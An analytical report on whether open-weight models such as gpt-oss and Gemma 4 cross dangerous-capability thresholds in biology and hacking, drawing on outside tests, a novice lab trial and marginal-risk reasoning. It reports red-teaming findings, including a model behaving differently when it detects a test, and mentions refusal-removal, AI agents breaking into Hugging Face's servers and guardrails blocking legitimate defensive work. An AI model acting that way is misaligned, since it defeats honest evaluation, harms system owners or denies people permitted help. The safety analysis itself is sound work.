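Comparing Gemma 4 31B with closed Gemini models that score similarly on general benchmarks is one way to estimate what the missing tests might have found. Google did report dangerous-capability results for two 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

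| | Gemma 4 31B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 84.3% | 86.4% | Not in the model card |
| Very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam, no tools) | 19.5% | 21.6% | 34.8% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 80.0% | 74.2% | 87.6% |
| Alert thresholds reached | No result in the model card or technical report | Cyber | Cyber and CBRN |

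Gemma 4 31B scores higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on programming, but the two models may have been tested on slightly different sets of problems, which could explain the lead. On the two sets of questions, Gemma scores about two points lower.

According to Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first of its models to reach the alert threshold for helping people with high-impact cyberattacks. The CCL, a higher threshold, was set at cutting the cost of such attacks at least tenfold, and neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Deep Think reached it. For CBRN, Google couldn't rule out that Deep Think had reached the CCL, so it launched the model with extra safeguards as a precaution.

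If Gemma 4 31B is about as good at science and programming as Gemini 2.5 Pro, it might be about as good at hacking too. It would then also have reached the cyber alert threshold, and Google's framework would have called for a closer look. Comparisons with OpenAI's models also suggest that a closer look was warranted. Gemma 4 31B scored slightly higher on GPQA Diamond than gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI considered capable enough to justify malicious fine-tuning. On Humanity's Last Exam, it scored within a point of o3, which OpenAI placed just below High in biology.

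But none of this shows that Gemma 4 is as dangerous as Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice science questions, while a cyberattack takes many steps, with tools that fail and systems that behave unexpectedly. Google's own results for the Gemma 4 family show that models with similar GPQA scores can differ widely on other tests. The 26B A4B model scored 82.3% on GPQA, only two points below the 31B model. But it scored 14% on the difficult command-line tasks, compared with 36% for the 31B model, and 8.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 19.5%. Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are also two points apart on GPQA, could differ just as much on other tests.

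Smaller models also tend to store fewer facts, even when they reason well. The largest Gemma 3 model answered 10% of a set of short factual questions correctly, while Gemini 2.0 Pro answered 44.3%. Someone trying to make a weapon would need many obscure details, and a small model is less likely to supply them. Web search makes up for some of this weakness, raising Gemma 4 31B's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 19.5% to 26.5%.

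The comparison is therefore a good reason to want Gemma 4's hacking and CBRN results, but it can't replace them. I suspect that Gemma 4 31B, as released, is weaker than Gemini 2.5 Pro in both fields, and that nobody outside Google can be very confident about how far fine-tuning would close the gap.

### Google's case for releasing Gemma

Google's main reason for publishing Gemma's weights is that openness can spread the benefits of AI across society. Its examples include Navarasa 2.0, a version of Gemma for 15 Indian languages, and ShieldGemma 2, which Google built to detect unsafe images. In its reports on Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, Google promises to share models only when it is confident that the benefits significantly outweigh the foreseeable risks. This test differs from a danger threshold because a model below every CCL could still fail it, and a model above one could pass.

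The argument from testing larger models still works fairly well for hacking. Deep Think solved only three of the 13 hard challenges, and Google judged it to be below both of the cyber CCLs in force at the time. Gemma 4 31B scored lower than Deep Think on the two general benchmarks for which Google published both models' scores, so it is probably below those CCLs too.

The argument is much weaker for CBRN, because Google hadn't decided whether Deep Think was above or below the CCL, so a weaker model could be on either side. To make the argument work, Google would have to compare Gemma 4 with a Gemini model it had clearly found to be below the CCL. It would also have to allow for fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

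Some of the safeguards around Deep Think have no equivalent for a downloaded model either. Google DeepMind reasoned that making a CBRN weapon would take a long time and many conversations with the model, which would give its monitoring many chances to detect the attempt. Google could then disable the account. Google can't monitor conversations or disable access when someone runs Gemma 4 on their own computer.

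Small models such as Gemma, which Google describes as lightweight, are improving quickly, although their size limits how much they can know. Google DeepMind reports that Gemma 4 E2B, which can run on a phone, roughly matches the largest Gemma 3 model despite having about a tenth as many parameters. Google also described that Gemma 3 model as comparable to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a flagship from about a year earlier. If Gemma models keep trailing the flagships by about a year, they will soon have the abilities that set off Google's alerts in 2025, if they don't already. A small model is also cheaper for an attacker to run and retrain.

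For Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, Google also argued that the release would have a "negligible effect" on overall risk because larger and more powerful open models already existed. The evidence for this was mixed. In March 2025, the largest Gemma 3 model ranked below only one open model, DeepSeek R1, on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. It ranked above a Llama model with 15 times as many parameters. Arena rankings measure which answers people prefer, not which models could help an attacker, but they show that larger models aren't always better.

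Google dropped the claim from its Gemma 4 report, although it had better evidence by then. In June 2026, at least seven larger open models ranked above Gemma 4 31B on the same site.

Google also filters its training data. It says it did "considerable safety filtering" of Gemma 3's training text. In the Gemma 4 model card, Google DeepMind lists filters for child sexual abuse material, personal and other sensitive data, and content that fails its quality or safety standards. It doesn't say whether these filters remove hazardous biology or chemistry, and it doesn't measure how they affect what the model knows. OpenAI's disappointing results from cutting gpt-oss's biology data suggest that this effect is worth measuring.

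Google's last argument is that safety measures should be proportionate to the risk, which is surely right in principle. Google doesn't need 15 experts to try planning attacks with a model small enough to run on a phone, and it could test the 31B model thoroughly and assume that the smaller ones are no more dangerous. But proportionate testing should increase as models improve, and the testing Google has described in its Gemma reports has decreased.

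### What Google and OpenAI disclosed

The Gemma columns below cover the technical report on each generation and, for Gemma 4, the model card.

| | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology or CBRN | Scores on several tests, with expert baselines | "Low", no score | "Low", no score | No result |
| Hacking | Scores | Scores | No result | No result |
| Malicious fine-tuning | In biology and hacking | None described | None described | None described |
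| Danger level | Below High in all three categories | No finding stated | General statement that Google upheld its framework | General statement that Google upheld its framework |
| Outside review of dangerous-capability tests | METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang | None described | None described | None described |

Some of the difference is understandable. OpenAI was returning to open language models after a long gap and had reason to expect close scrutiny. Google has released Gemma models regularly since 2024. Its 2025 report on Gemma 3 said it had received no reports of malicious use so far, though it can't monitor private copies.

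It is harder to explain why Google disclosed so much more about Deep Think, a closed model that it could monitor, change or withdraw at any time. The Deep Think model card gives a verdict on each CCL, describes the expert exercise and summarises interim results from outside testers. Gemma 4 31B probably didn't need a 20-page document of that kind, but Google could have published two lines giving the model's scores on the 102 capture-the-flag challenges and on the CBRN questions it already had.

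## What has been learned about gpt-oss and Gemma since their release?

Outside tests published since August 2025 mostly support OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss was below High capability. The support is stronger for hacking than for biology, where the released model beats experts on several written tests. A large laboratory trial of similar or stronger models found that they gave novices modest help with most tasks, but the trial was still too small to rule out a bigger effect. There is much less evidence about Gemma, which the broadest outside comparisons leave out.

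### How a mistake could come to light

An outside tester might get higher scores from a released model than its developer did, perhaps by giving it better tools or more training. A trial might show that novices do much better at laboratory work with the model than without it. Or someone might use the model in an attack, and investigators might find that the attack would have failed without it.

If none of this happens, the reason matters. Bad scores on hard tests are evidence that a model hasn't crossed a danger threshold, because a serious attempt to find dangerous capabilities has failed. A lack of reported attacks means only that we have no evidence from attacks that the model has crossed one, since it may be that nobody has tried.

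### Meta's biology tests

Some of the most detailed outside results for gpt-oss come from a competitor, Meta. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains why Meta considered its open-weight programming model, Code World Model, safe to publish. Meta compared that model with three open models already available, including gpt-oss-120b. It set gpt-oss to its highest reasoning effort but did no malicious fine-tuning.

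| Test | Experts | gpt-oss-120b | Best of the other three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.0% | 40.7% | 27.3% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31.0% | 48.1% | 39.4% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33.0% | 47.4% | 41.8% |
| Finding mistakes in protocols (BioLP-Bench) | Not given | 25.0% | 17.7% |
| Protocols for harmless stand-ins for dangerous organisms (Meta's own test) | Not given | 50.3% | 51.0% |

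The first three tests come from SecureBio, and gpt-oss beat the experts on all of them by more than the margin of error. Before release, SecureBio found that the maliciously trained version scored about the same as o3 on its tests, so these scores don't contradict OpenAI's assessment. But they show that someone can get expert-level answers without retraining the model. On the virology test, Meta's score for the ordinary model is three points below the 43.8% reported for o3, although the two scores may be based on different selections of questions.

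Meta's results also support OpenAI's main reason for its verdict, that gpt-oss is bad at fixing protocols. All four models scored below human experts on ProtocolQA, which Meta ran in its original multiple-choice form. BioLP-Bench tests whether a model can find the mistake that would ruin an experiment and ignore harmless changes. gpt-oss did better than the other models on it but still got three out of four questions wrong.

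Meta had no obvious motive to make gpt-oss look weak, because a high score for gpt-oss helped its case that Code World Model added little to what people could already download. But Meta assumed that an attacker would not be an expert in language models, and it left fine-tuning for future work. In two of Meta's private tests, gpt-oss also refused 3% to 4% of the questions. Its scores are therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could get from it.

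Newer open models have since outperformed gpt-oss. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares the company's first open-weight model with twelve others, including gpt-oss-120b but not Gemma. The two best models scored about 59% on the molecular biology test, roughly 12 points above Meta's figure for gpt-oss. Reflection AI also used gpt-oss-120b as one of three graders of other models' biology answers, a small example of how open weights can help safety testing.

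### Two very different hacking scores

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, has used gpt-oss as an American comparison when evaluating Chinese models. Its assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking, published in December 2025, includes scores on Cybench, a public set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag hacking challenges. gpt-oss scored 49.5%, slightly above Anthropic's Opus 4 at 46.9% but well below GPT-5 at 73.5%. On CVE-Bench, another hacking test, gpt-oss scored 42.2%, while Opus 4 and GPT-5, both closed models, scored about 66%.

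In Meta's tests, gpt-oss-120b scored only 27.5% on Cybench, even though Meta counted a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. Meta gave the model just two basic tools and limited each attempt to 15 minutes, though it had found that extra time added almost nothing. It also noticed "soft refusals", in which the model described a strategy in general terms instead of carrying it out, and suggested that these might help explain why the model solved none of the hard challenges.

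The two testers' scores were 22 points apart. When OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss specifically for hacking, none of their methods added more than four points. The comparison is rough, because CAISI's table lists the model only as "gpt-oss", without its size, but it suggests that an attacker might gain more from a better set-up than from malicious training.

A model that scores well on separate puzzles may still be unable to carry out a whole attack. Meta also tested the models on ten practice machines from Hack The Box, a training site for security professionals. It told them what kinds of weakness to look for, and whenever a model failed a step, Meta gave it the answer so that it could try the next one. Even with this help, gpt-oss didn't fully break into any of the machines, though it completed 42% of the intermediate steps on average. It also solved two of 12 private challenges that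 required a working exploit from start to finish, and both were easy ones.

These failures match the zeros OpenAI recorded on its simulated networks, and they are good evidence that gpt-oss falls short of High in cybersecurity. The evidence is weaker than it could be because Meta's set-up apparently elicited so little of the model's ability on Cybench.

### Better tools around the same weights

CAISI sometimes gets lower scores than other testers. It measured gpt-oss at 42.6% on the software test SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI reported 62.4% for the larger model. On the science test GPQA, CAISI measured 71.2% and OpenAI reported 80.1%. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, tools and the amount of text a model may produce.

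None of this shows that anyone has raised gpt-oss above the level OpenAI measured with its retrained version, but it does show how much a score depends on the tester and their tools. A model too disorganised to finish an attack on its own may do better inside software that tracks its progress and checks its work.

Tests of AI agents would be the best way to notice such gains in biology. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that models already match or exceed experts on some of its biosecurity tasks for agents. Before gpt-oss came out, SecureBio tested the retrained model on agent tasks in screening and in designing DNA fragments, according to OpenAI's model card. Repeating those tasks every year with the same gpt-oss weights and the latest tools would show directly whether the 2025 verdict still holds.

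For Gemma, public weights have let outsiders study the model's internal activity, which they can't do with a closed model. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) examines how Gemma 2 and the phone-sized Gemma 4 E2B refuse dangerous biology questions. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that break down a model's internal activity into simpler parts. Training the autoencoder for Gemma 4 took about 35 minutes on a rented graphics processor, and training one for a version of Gemma 2 ran on a card with only 4 GB of memory.

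The resulting tool reproduced Gemma 4's internal activity well, but nobody has validated it as a detector of hazardous content. Even a perfect detector would be more useful for checking whether a refusal is genuine than for measuring how much the model could help someone build a weapon.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help people with almost no laboratory experience do hands-on biology. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory over eight weeks.

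The participants received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models, but nobody taught them biology. Each participant then got a goal, such as keeping human cells alive through three rounds of regrowth, and had to work out the method alone. They also had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus made up the core sequence, which models how someone might build a virus from its genetic code. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed it, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%), a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

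The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the share of participants who reached each step was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling of the chance of success. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

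The main result is less informative than it looks because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. Given the internet group's actual completion rate, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completion.

The participants' experiences help explain the modest benefit. AI models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, mistakes that novices have trouble spotting. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most. By the end, people who had AI thought it was less useful than they had in the second week, while people without it had become more convinced that it would have helped.

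Novices gain much more from AI when the whole task happens on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one DNA fragment design task, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. On long written virology problems, however, novices did about as well without AI. The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that good test scores can exaggerate a model's danger.

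### Does the trial apply to gpt-oss and Gemma?

The participants used neither gpt-oss nor Gemma. They could choose any current model from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic and switch between them. The options at the start included o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available on 7 August 2025. These models ran without the separate safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests.

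The trial is reassuring about gpt-oss. The closed models were mostly at least as capable as gpt-oss and, unlike it, could analyze photographs of failed experiments. If novices got only modest help from all of them together, they would probably have got no more from gpt-oss alone. The same argument applies less strongly to Gemma 4 31B. Its general test scores are close to those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google hasn't published any biology scores for Gemma 4 to support the comparison.

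The trial also comes unusually close to measuring what the companies say they want to measure. Its control group could use the internet but not AI tools, which is close to the baseline in both companies' frameworks. But OpenAI has never put a number on the "meaningful" help that makes a model High in biology, so a reader could take an estimate of 1.4 as either falling short of High or reaching it.

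Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. They mention Biomni Lab, a newer system with specialised biology training that makes fewer of the sequence-analysis mistakes that held the participants back. People are also getting better at using AI, and someone planning an attack might spend years on it instead of eight weeks.

Other features of the trial made the work easier than an attacker's, since participants didn't have to find or equip a laboratory, obtain restricted materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but funders had no authority over the design. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

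### PromptLock

On 26 August 2025, three weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss, the security company ESET reported what it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. According to Infosecurity Magazine, this program, PromptLock, used a locally hosted copy of gpt-oss-20b to write malicious scripts as it ran. ESET had not seen it used in a real attack.

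PromptLock turned out to be a research project at New York University. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that the researchers uploaded their prototype to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, without clearly marking it as academic work. The prototype did not work outside the laboratory. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) lists it in a database of AI incidents and hazards as a credible future threat that had caused no harm.

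The PromptLock prototype shows that a small open model can serve as a working part of ransomware, at least in a simulation. In the researchers' tests, language models carried out complete campaigns on personal computers, business servers and industrial control systems. This is weak evidence about whether gpt-oss reaches the High threshold, because criminals ran ransomware campaigns long before they had language models, and a laboratory test doesn't show that gpt-oss could help anyone get past a well-defended company's security.

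The case is better evidence of how hard misuse is to trace. ESET's specialists examined the program and still mistook a university project for the work of criminals. They could examine it only because its makers had uploaded it to a public service. Because the model ran locally, OpenAI had no usage logs that could have revealed the project or identified the people behind it.

### OpenAI's red-teaming contest

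OpenAI also invited the public to look for new vulnerabilities and harmful behaviour in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller model, a practice known as red-teaming. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company launched the contest on 5 August 2025, the day of the release, with a prize fund of $500,000. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that more than 600 teams and 5,900 participants took part.

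One of the top 20 entries, from a team at MCML, a German machine learning centre, studied weaknesses in safety measures that depend on a model's own reasoning. Holistic AI, which won one of the ten top places, concluded that organisations need to oversee the whole system built around a model as well as the model itself. This is sensible, but it also suits Holistic AI's business, which sells software for that purpose.

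ndurner, in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, describes an entry that received an honourable mention. It found that gpt-oss-20b did not reliably follow its hierarchy of instructions, much as OpenAI had found with the larger model. It also reported "evaluation-aware" inconsistency, meaning that the model behaved differently when a prompt seemed to be part of a test.

That last finding matters most for the danger threshold. If a model does worse when it recognises a test, capability tests will make it look safer than it is. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning offers some protection against this, because it rewarded the model for doing well on dangerous tasks. Most of the other flaws concern the model's refusals and obedience, which an attacker with the weights can change anyway.

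The contest drew far more people than OpenAI's pre-release review, which had three outside reviewers. But the contest began only after the weights were public, so its findings could improve only later models.

### What the developers can still see

In its technical report on Gemma 4, Google DeepMind says it is committed to "monitoring downstream model usage". Google can count downloads, look at the modified versions people publish and read research that uses Gemma. None of this covers private copies, which a careful attacker would use.

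Public statistics contain little information about modified versions that no longer refuse requests. Google's count of Gemma variants, for instance, also includes harmless ones. CAISI warns that open-weight models in general are vulnerable to "abliteration" and other ways of removing refusals. Even the person who publishes such a version may never learn how others use it.

gpt-oss spread quickly, too. When Kimi K2 Thinking had been out for a month, people had downloaded it from Hugging Face less than 5% as often as they had downloaded gpt-oss over the same period after its release, according to CAISI. Most of those downloads were surely innocent. Wide use makes any single case of misuse harder to pick out.

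Monitoring closed models doesn't fill the gap either. If OpenAI or Google bans someone from a closed product, that person can continue with a downloaded model, and the company will see only that the account is inactive.

### Why the lack of a catastrophe says little

Suppose Ryan Greenblatt was right to put the chance that gpt-oss was High in biology at 25%. Suppose also that a High model has a one in 20 chance of causing a noticeable attack in its first year, and that a model below High has no chance of causing one. After a year without a noticeable attack, the estimate should fall from 25% to about 24%. If a High model's chance of causing one were one in 1,000, the estimate would hardly change.

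Catastrophes would be rare even if the model were dangerous. Few people want to cause mass death, and most of those who do lack the patience, money or skill to carry out a biological attack. Preparation also takes a long time, so someone who downloaded the model in August 2025 to plan an attack might still be far from ready.

If an attack happened, investigators would have to find out which model the attacker used. A company that runs a closed model might have the conversations on its servers, but the evidence from an open model might exist only on a computer that the attacker has wiped. An attacker who used gpt-oss only for questions that a closed model refused would leave an incomplete record on the company's servers.

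Investigators would then have to decide whether the model had made a difference. Five people in the Boston trial completed the core sequence without any AI. If one of them had been a terrorist with gpt-oss on a laptop, blaming the model would have been natural but wrong. Investigators could just as easily make the opposite mistake, since an attacker who learned a crucial step from gpt-oss might appear to have learned it from a textbook.

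The absence of reported harm is somewhat more informative for hacking, because attacks are far more common and take less time, and security companies constantly collect samples of malicious software. If gpt-oss had suddenly allowed unskilled people to break into well-defended companies, someone would probably have noticed a change, even without knowing its cause. Smaller effects, such as making an experienced criminal somewhat faster, could easily go unnoticed.

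### The evidence for each model

| Model and field | Evidence that it is below the threshold | Evidence that leaves room for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, biology | Below experts at fixing protocols in OpenAI's and Meta's tests; modest help from similar models in the Boston trial | Beats experts on three SecureBio tests without retraining; the trial could not rule out a doubling of success |
| gpt-oss, hacking | Completed no whole attack in OpenAI's simulated networks or on Meta's practice machines | CAISI's Cybench score is far above Meta's |
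| gpt-oss, AI research | 42.6% on SWE-bench Verified in CAISI's test, compared with 63.0% for GPT-5 | OpenAI did no malicious fine-tuning in this field |
| Gemma 4, CBRN | Indirect: the Boston trial included Gemini 2.5 | No published score from Google, despite a large gain in general science |
| Gemma 4, hacking | Indirect: it is weaker on general tests than Deep Think, which was below Google's CCLs | No published score from Google; close on general tests to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached an alert threshold |

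There is evidence that gpt-oss is below the danger thresholds in all three fields. The evidence is strong for hacking and AI research and moderate for biology, where the best trial used other models and a key part of the threshold has no number. For Gemma 4, there is mostly just no evidence that it has crossed a threshold, plus some inference from Google's closed models. That inference makes it likely that Gemma 4 is below the hacking CCLs, but it is much less helpful for biological and chemical weapons.

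Outsiders could fill part of this gap without Google's permission. Cybench and Gemma 4's weights are both public, so a university group could run the benchmark on the model and publish a score. Biology would be harder to test, because SecureBio keeps most of its tests private and a serious attempt at malicious fine-tuning needs expertise, money and careful security. Google already has the staff and test questions for this.

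## Can comparison with existing open models justify one release after another?

Comparison with existing open models can justify releasing a model that is no better than what people can already download, but not a series of models that are each slightly better than the last, because small steps add up and can take open models past a danger threshold. In the first half of 2026, the best open models were roughly four to eight months behind the best closed ones, but in general ability they had caught up with models that OpenAI treats as having High capability in biology. It is less clear whether the open models have reached High capability themselves, especially in biology, where there is much less public evidence than for hacking.

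### The case for publishing one more model

If attackers can already download a model that is just as useful for making a weapon, publishing another gives them nothing new. But a hospital or government office might refuse to run a Chinese model for legal or security reasons and be glad to use an American one, while an attacker is unlikely to care where a model comes from. A second model of equal ability could therefore expand legitimate use much more than misuse.

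*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that users can rely on an open model because its developer can't change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also needs access to the weights.

Open models can also help defenders. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the company tried to investigate with advanced closed models. Their guardrails misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Some signatories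 publish open models or sell the chips that run them, but the Hugging Face case illustrates their point well. It doesn't show that the next open model needs to be more capable than the ones Hugging Face already had.

A new model may also behave better than the ones it competes with. Meta found that gpt-oss-120b showed undesirable behaviour substantially less often than most of the open models Meta tested. Reflection AI reports that its Beam model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Casual misuse might fall if people switch to such models from more permissive ones.

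Meta's release of Code World Model is probably the clearest use of the marginal-risk argument. Meta said it published the weights because it had concluded that the model created no frontier risks beyond those already present in the AI ecosystem. On one multiple-choice test of hazardous hacking knowledge, Code World Model scored 63.6%, slightly above gpt-oss-120b but well below Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick, at 70.5%. If tests like this measure how useful a model is to an attacker, the release did not improve on the best model attackers could already use.

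### Equal scores at different prices

Two models with the same score can pose different risks if one is much cheaper to run. On narrow hacking tasks, AISI found that the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's closed Opus 4.5. On the tasks both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, and the real costs may differ.

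OpenAI's researchers estimated that gpt-oss might need hundreds of attempts to solve most professional hacking challenges, so a developer that compares only scores would miss the danger of making those attempts cheap. A similar concern applies to Meta's Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters, while one of the models Meta compared it with has 480 billion. A smaller model runs on less equipment, so more people can use it privately, for good or bad purposes.

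### How small steps add up

Suppose we could score dangerous ability on a single scale, with the danger threshold at 60 and the best open model at 45. These numbers are invented. Five developers then release models one after another, each scoring three points higher than the best open model before it.

| Release | Best open model before | New model | Points still below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
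| 1 | 45 | 48 | 12 |
| 2 | 48 | 51 | 9 |
| 3 | 51 | 54 | 6 |
| 4 | 54 | 57 | 3 |
| 5 | 57 | 60 | 0 |

Every developer can truthfully claim that its model is only slightly better than one people can already download. But five such releases in a row could raise open models' score on a test of dangerous capabilities by 15 points in all, with the fifth model reaching the danger threshold.

The same problem appears if we count harm instead of points. Let H(x) be the harm we should expect when the best open model scores x. The first release adds H(48) − H(45), the second adds H(51) − H(48), and so on, for a total of H(60) − H(45) over the five releases. Each developer compares only the harm its own release adds with the benefits of that release, so all five might publish even if the total harm is more than any of them would accept.

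If harm rises steeply near the threshold, the fifth release adds much more harm than the first, even though each raises the test score by three points. A developer that could measure marginal risk directly would notice this, but in practice developers compare test scores, which don't show the difference.

Imprecise tests make the problem worse. If the tests in the example were accurate only to within four points, all five developers could honestly report no clear improvement over the previous model. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss were also imprecise, and Wallace and colleagues described the retrained model as "within noise or marginally above" the best open models in biology.

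If every developer followed a rule that allowed no improvement over the best open model, successive releases could not become more capable. A single developer that ignored the rule could raise the baseline for everyone else, though, and OpenAI and Meta both left some room for improvement. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not "substantially" advance what open models could do in biology, and Meta concluded that Code World Model was unlikely to "meaningfully" increase risk. Neither gave a number for how large an advance would have been too large.

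OpenAI's own researchers, Wallace and colleagues, argue that developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could gradually reach High or Critical capability without any clear jump. They still gave marginal risk extra weight because a developer can do so little after publishing a model's weights. That reasoning seems incomplete, since being unable to undo a release is at least as good a reason to consider absolute risk.

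OpenAI did apply an absolute limit to gpt-oss when it concluded that the model was below High. In the invented example, a developer with the same limit would not make the fifth release, however small the step. This is the main advantage of a fixed threshold over a comparison with rivals. A developer loses that advantage if it makes an exception whenever a rival has published something similar, which OpenAI's and Google's frameworks both allow to some extent.

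### The steps open models have taken

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into a single measure of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its table includes these five open-weight models from China:

| Model | Released | ECI | Gain over the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | |
| Qwen3-235B (July version) | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | 3.6 |
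| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 1.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 3.4 |

Each step was at most four points and within the margin of error, but together they added up to more than nine points in under 11 months. In that time, the open models passed o3 (ECI 147.3), the closed model that OpenAI had put just below High in biology.

This shows that the series in the invented example is realistic. It doesn't establish that Kimi K2.6 is High in any category, because the index measures general ability rather than danger.

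gpt-oss-120b has an ECI of 140.8, lower than DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which both came out before it. In general ability, OpenAI's release apparently did not advance open models at all. This supports OpenAI's view that the marginal risk was small, although gpt-oss did beat its open rivals on one test of fixing laboratory protocols.

### How far behind are open models?

The estimates of the gap between open and closed models vary with the tests and the definition of catching up.

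| Evaluator | Open model | Tests | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best available each day, January to May 2026 | Many general benchmarks | 4, or 6 by a stricter method |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow hacking tasks | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking, software, science, reasoning and mathematics | About 8 |

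For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To allow for chance, it repeatedly resampled the test scores and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This standard is generous, and when Epoch AI instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the average gap grew from four months to six.

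Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so by its measure the gap has grown slightly. AISI found that the gap has shrunk for hacking, where open models had been six to ten months behind through most of 2025. Both findings could be right, because a model can improve at hacking faster than it improves in general.

Epoch AI warns that it may be underestimating the gap between open and closed models. Open models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public tests. The companies with the best closed models also don't always release them.

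CAISI found a clear example of the first problem. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, DeepSeek V4 looked about as capable as leading American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's own tests, some of them private, it performed like GPT-5, released eight months earlier. DeepSeek V4 scored 90% on the science test GPQA Diamond, close to the 91% scored by Anthropic's Opus 4.6. But it scored 44% against Opus 4.6's 60% on a private test of translating programs into other programming languages, and about 32% against 46% on difficult hacking challenges.

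The marginal-risk argument depends on knowing how capable existing open models are. A developer that judges rival open models by their published scores may overestimate them, and so underestimate how much risk its own release would add.

### When would open models match a "High" closed model?

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released on 5 February 2026, was the first product that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but couldn't rule it out.

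If open models stayed four months behind, they should have matched GPT-5.3-Codex in early June 2026. The date would be early September with a seven-month gap and early October with CAISI's eight-month gap, and all three dates have passed.

Direct tests partly confirm the earliest date. GLM-5.2 came out in June, and AISI found it about as good as GPT-5.3-Codex on narrow hacking tasks at every difficulty level. But in the simulated network attack, it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, though a complete attack is closer to what OpenAI means by High.

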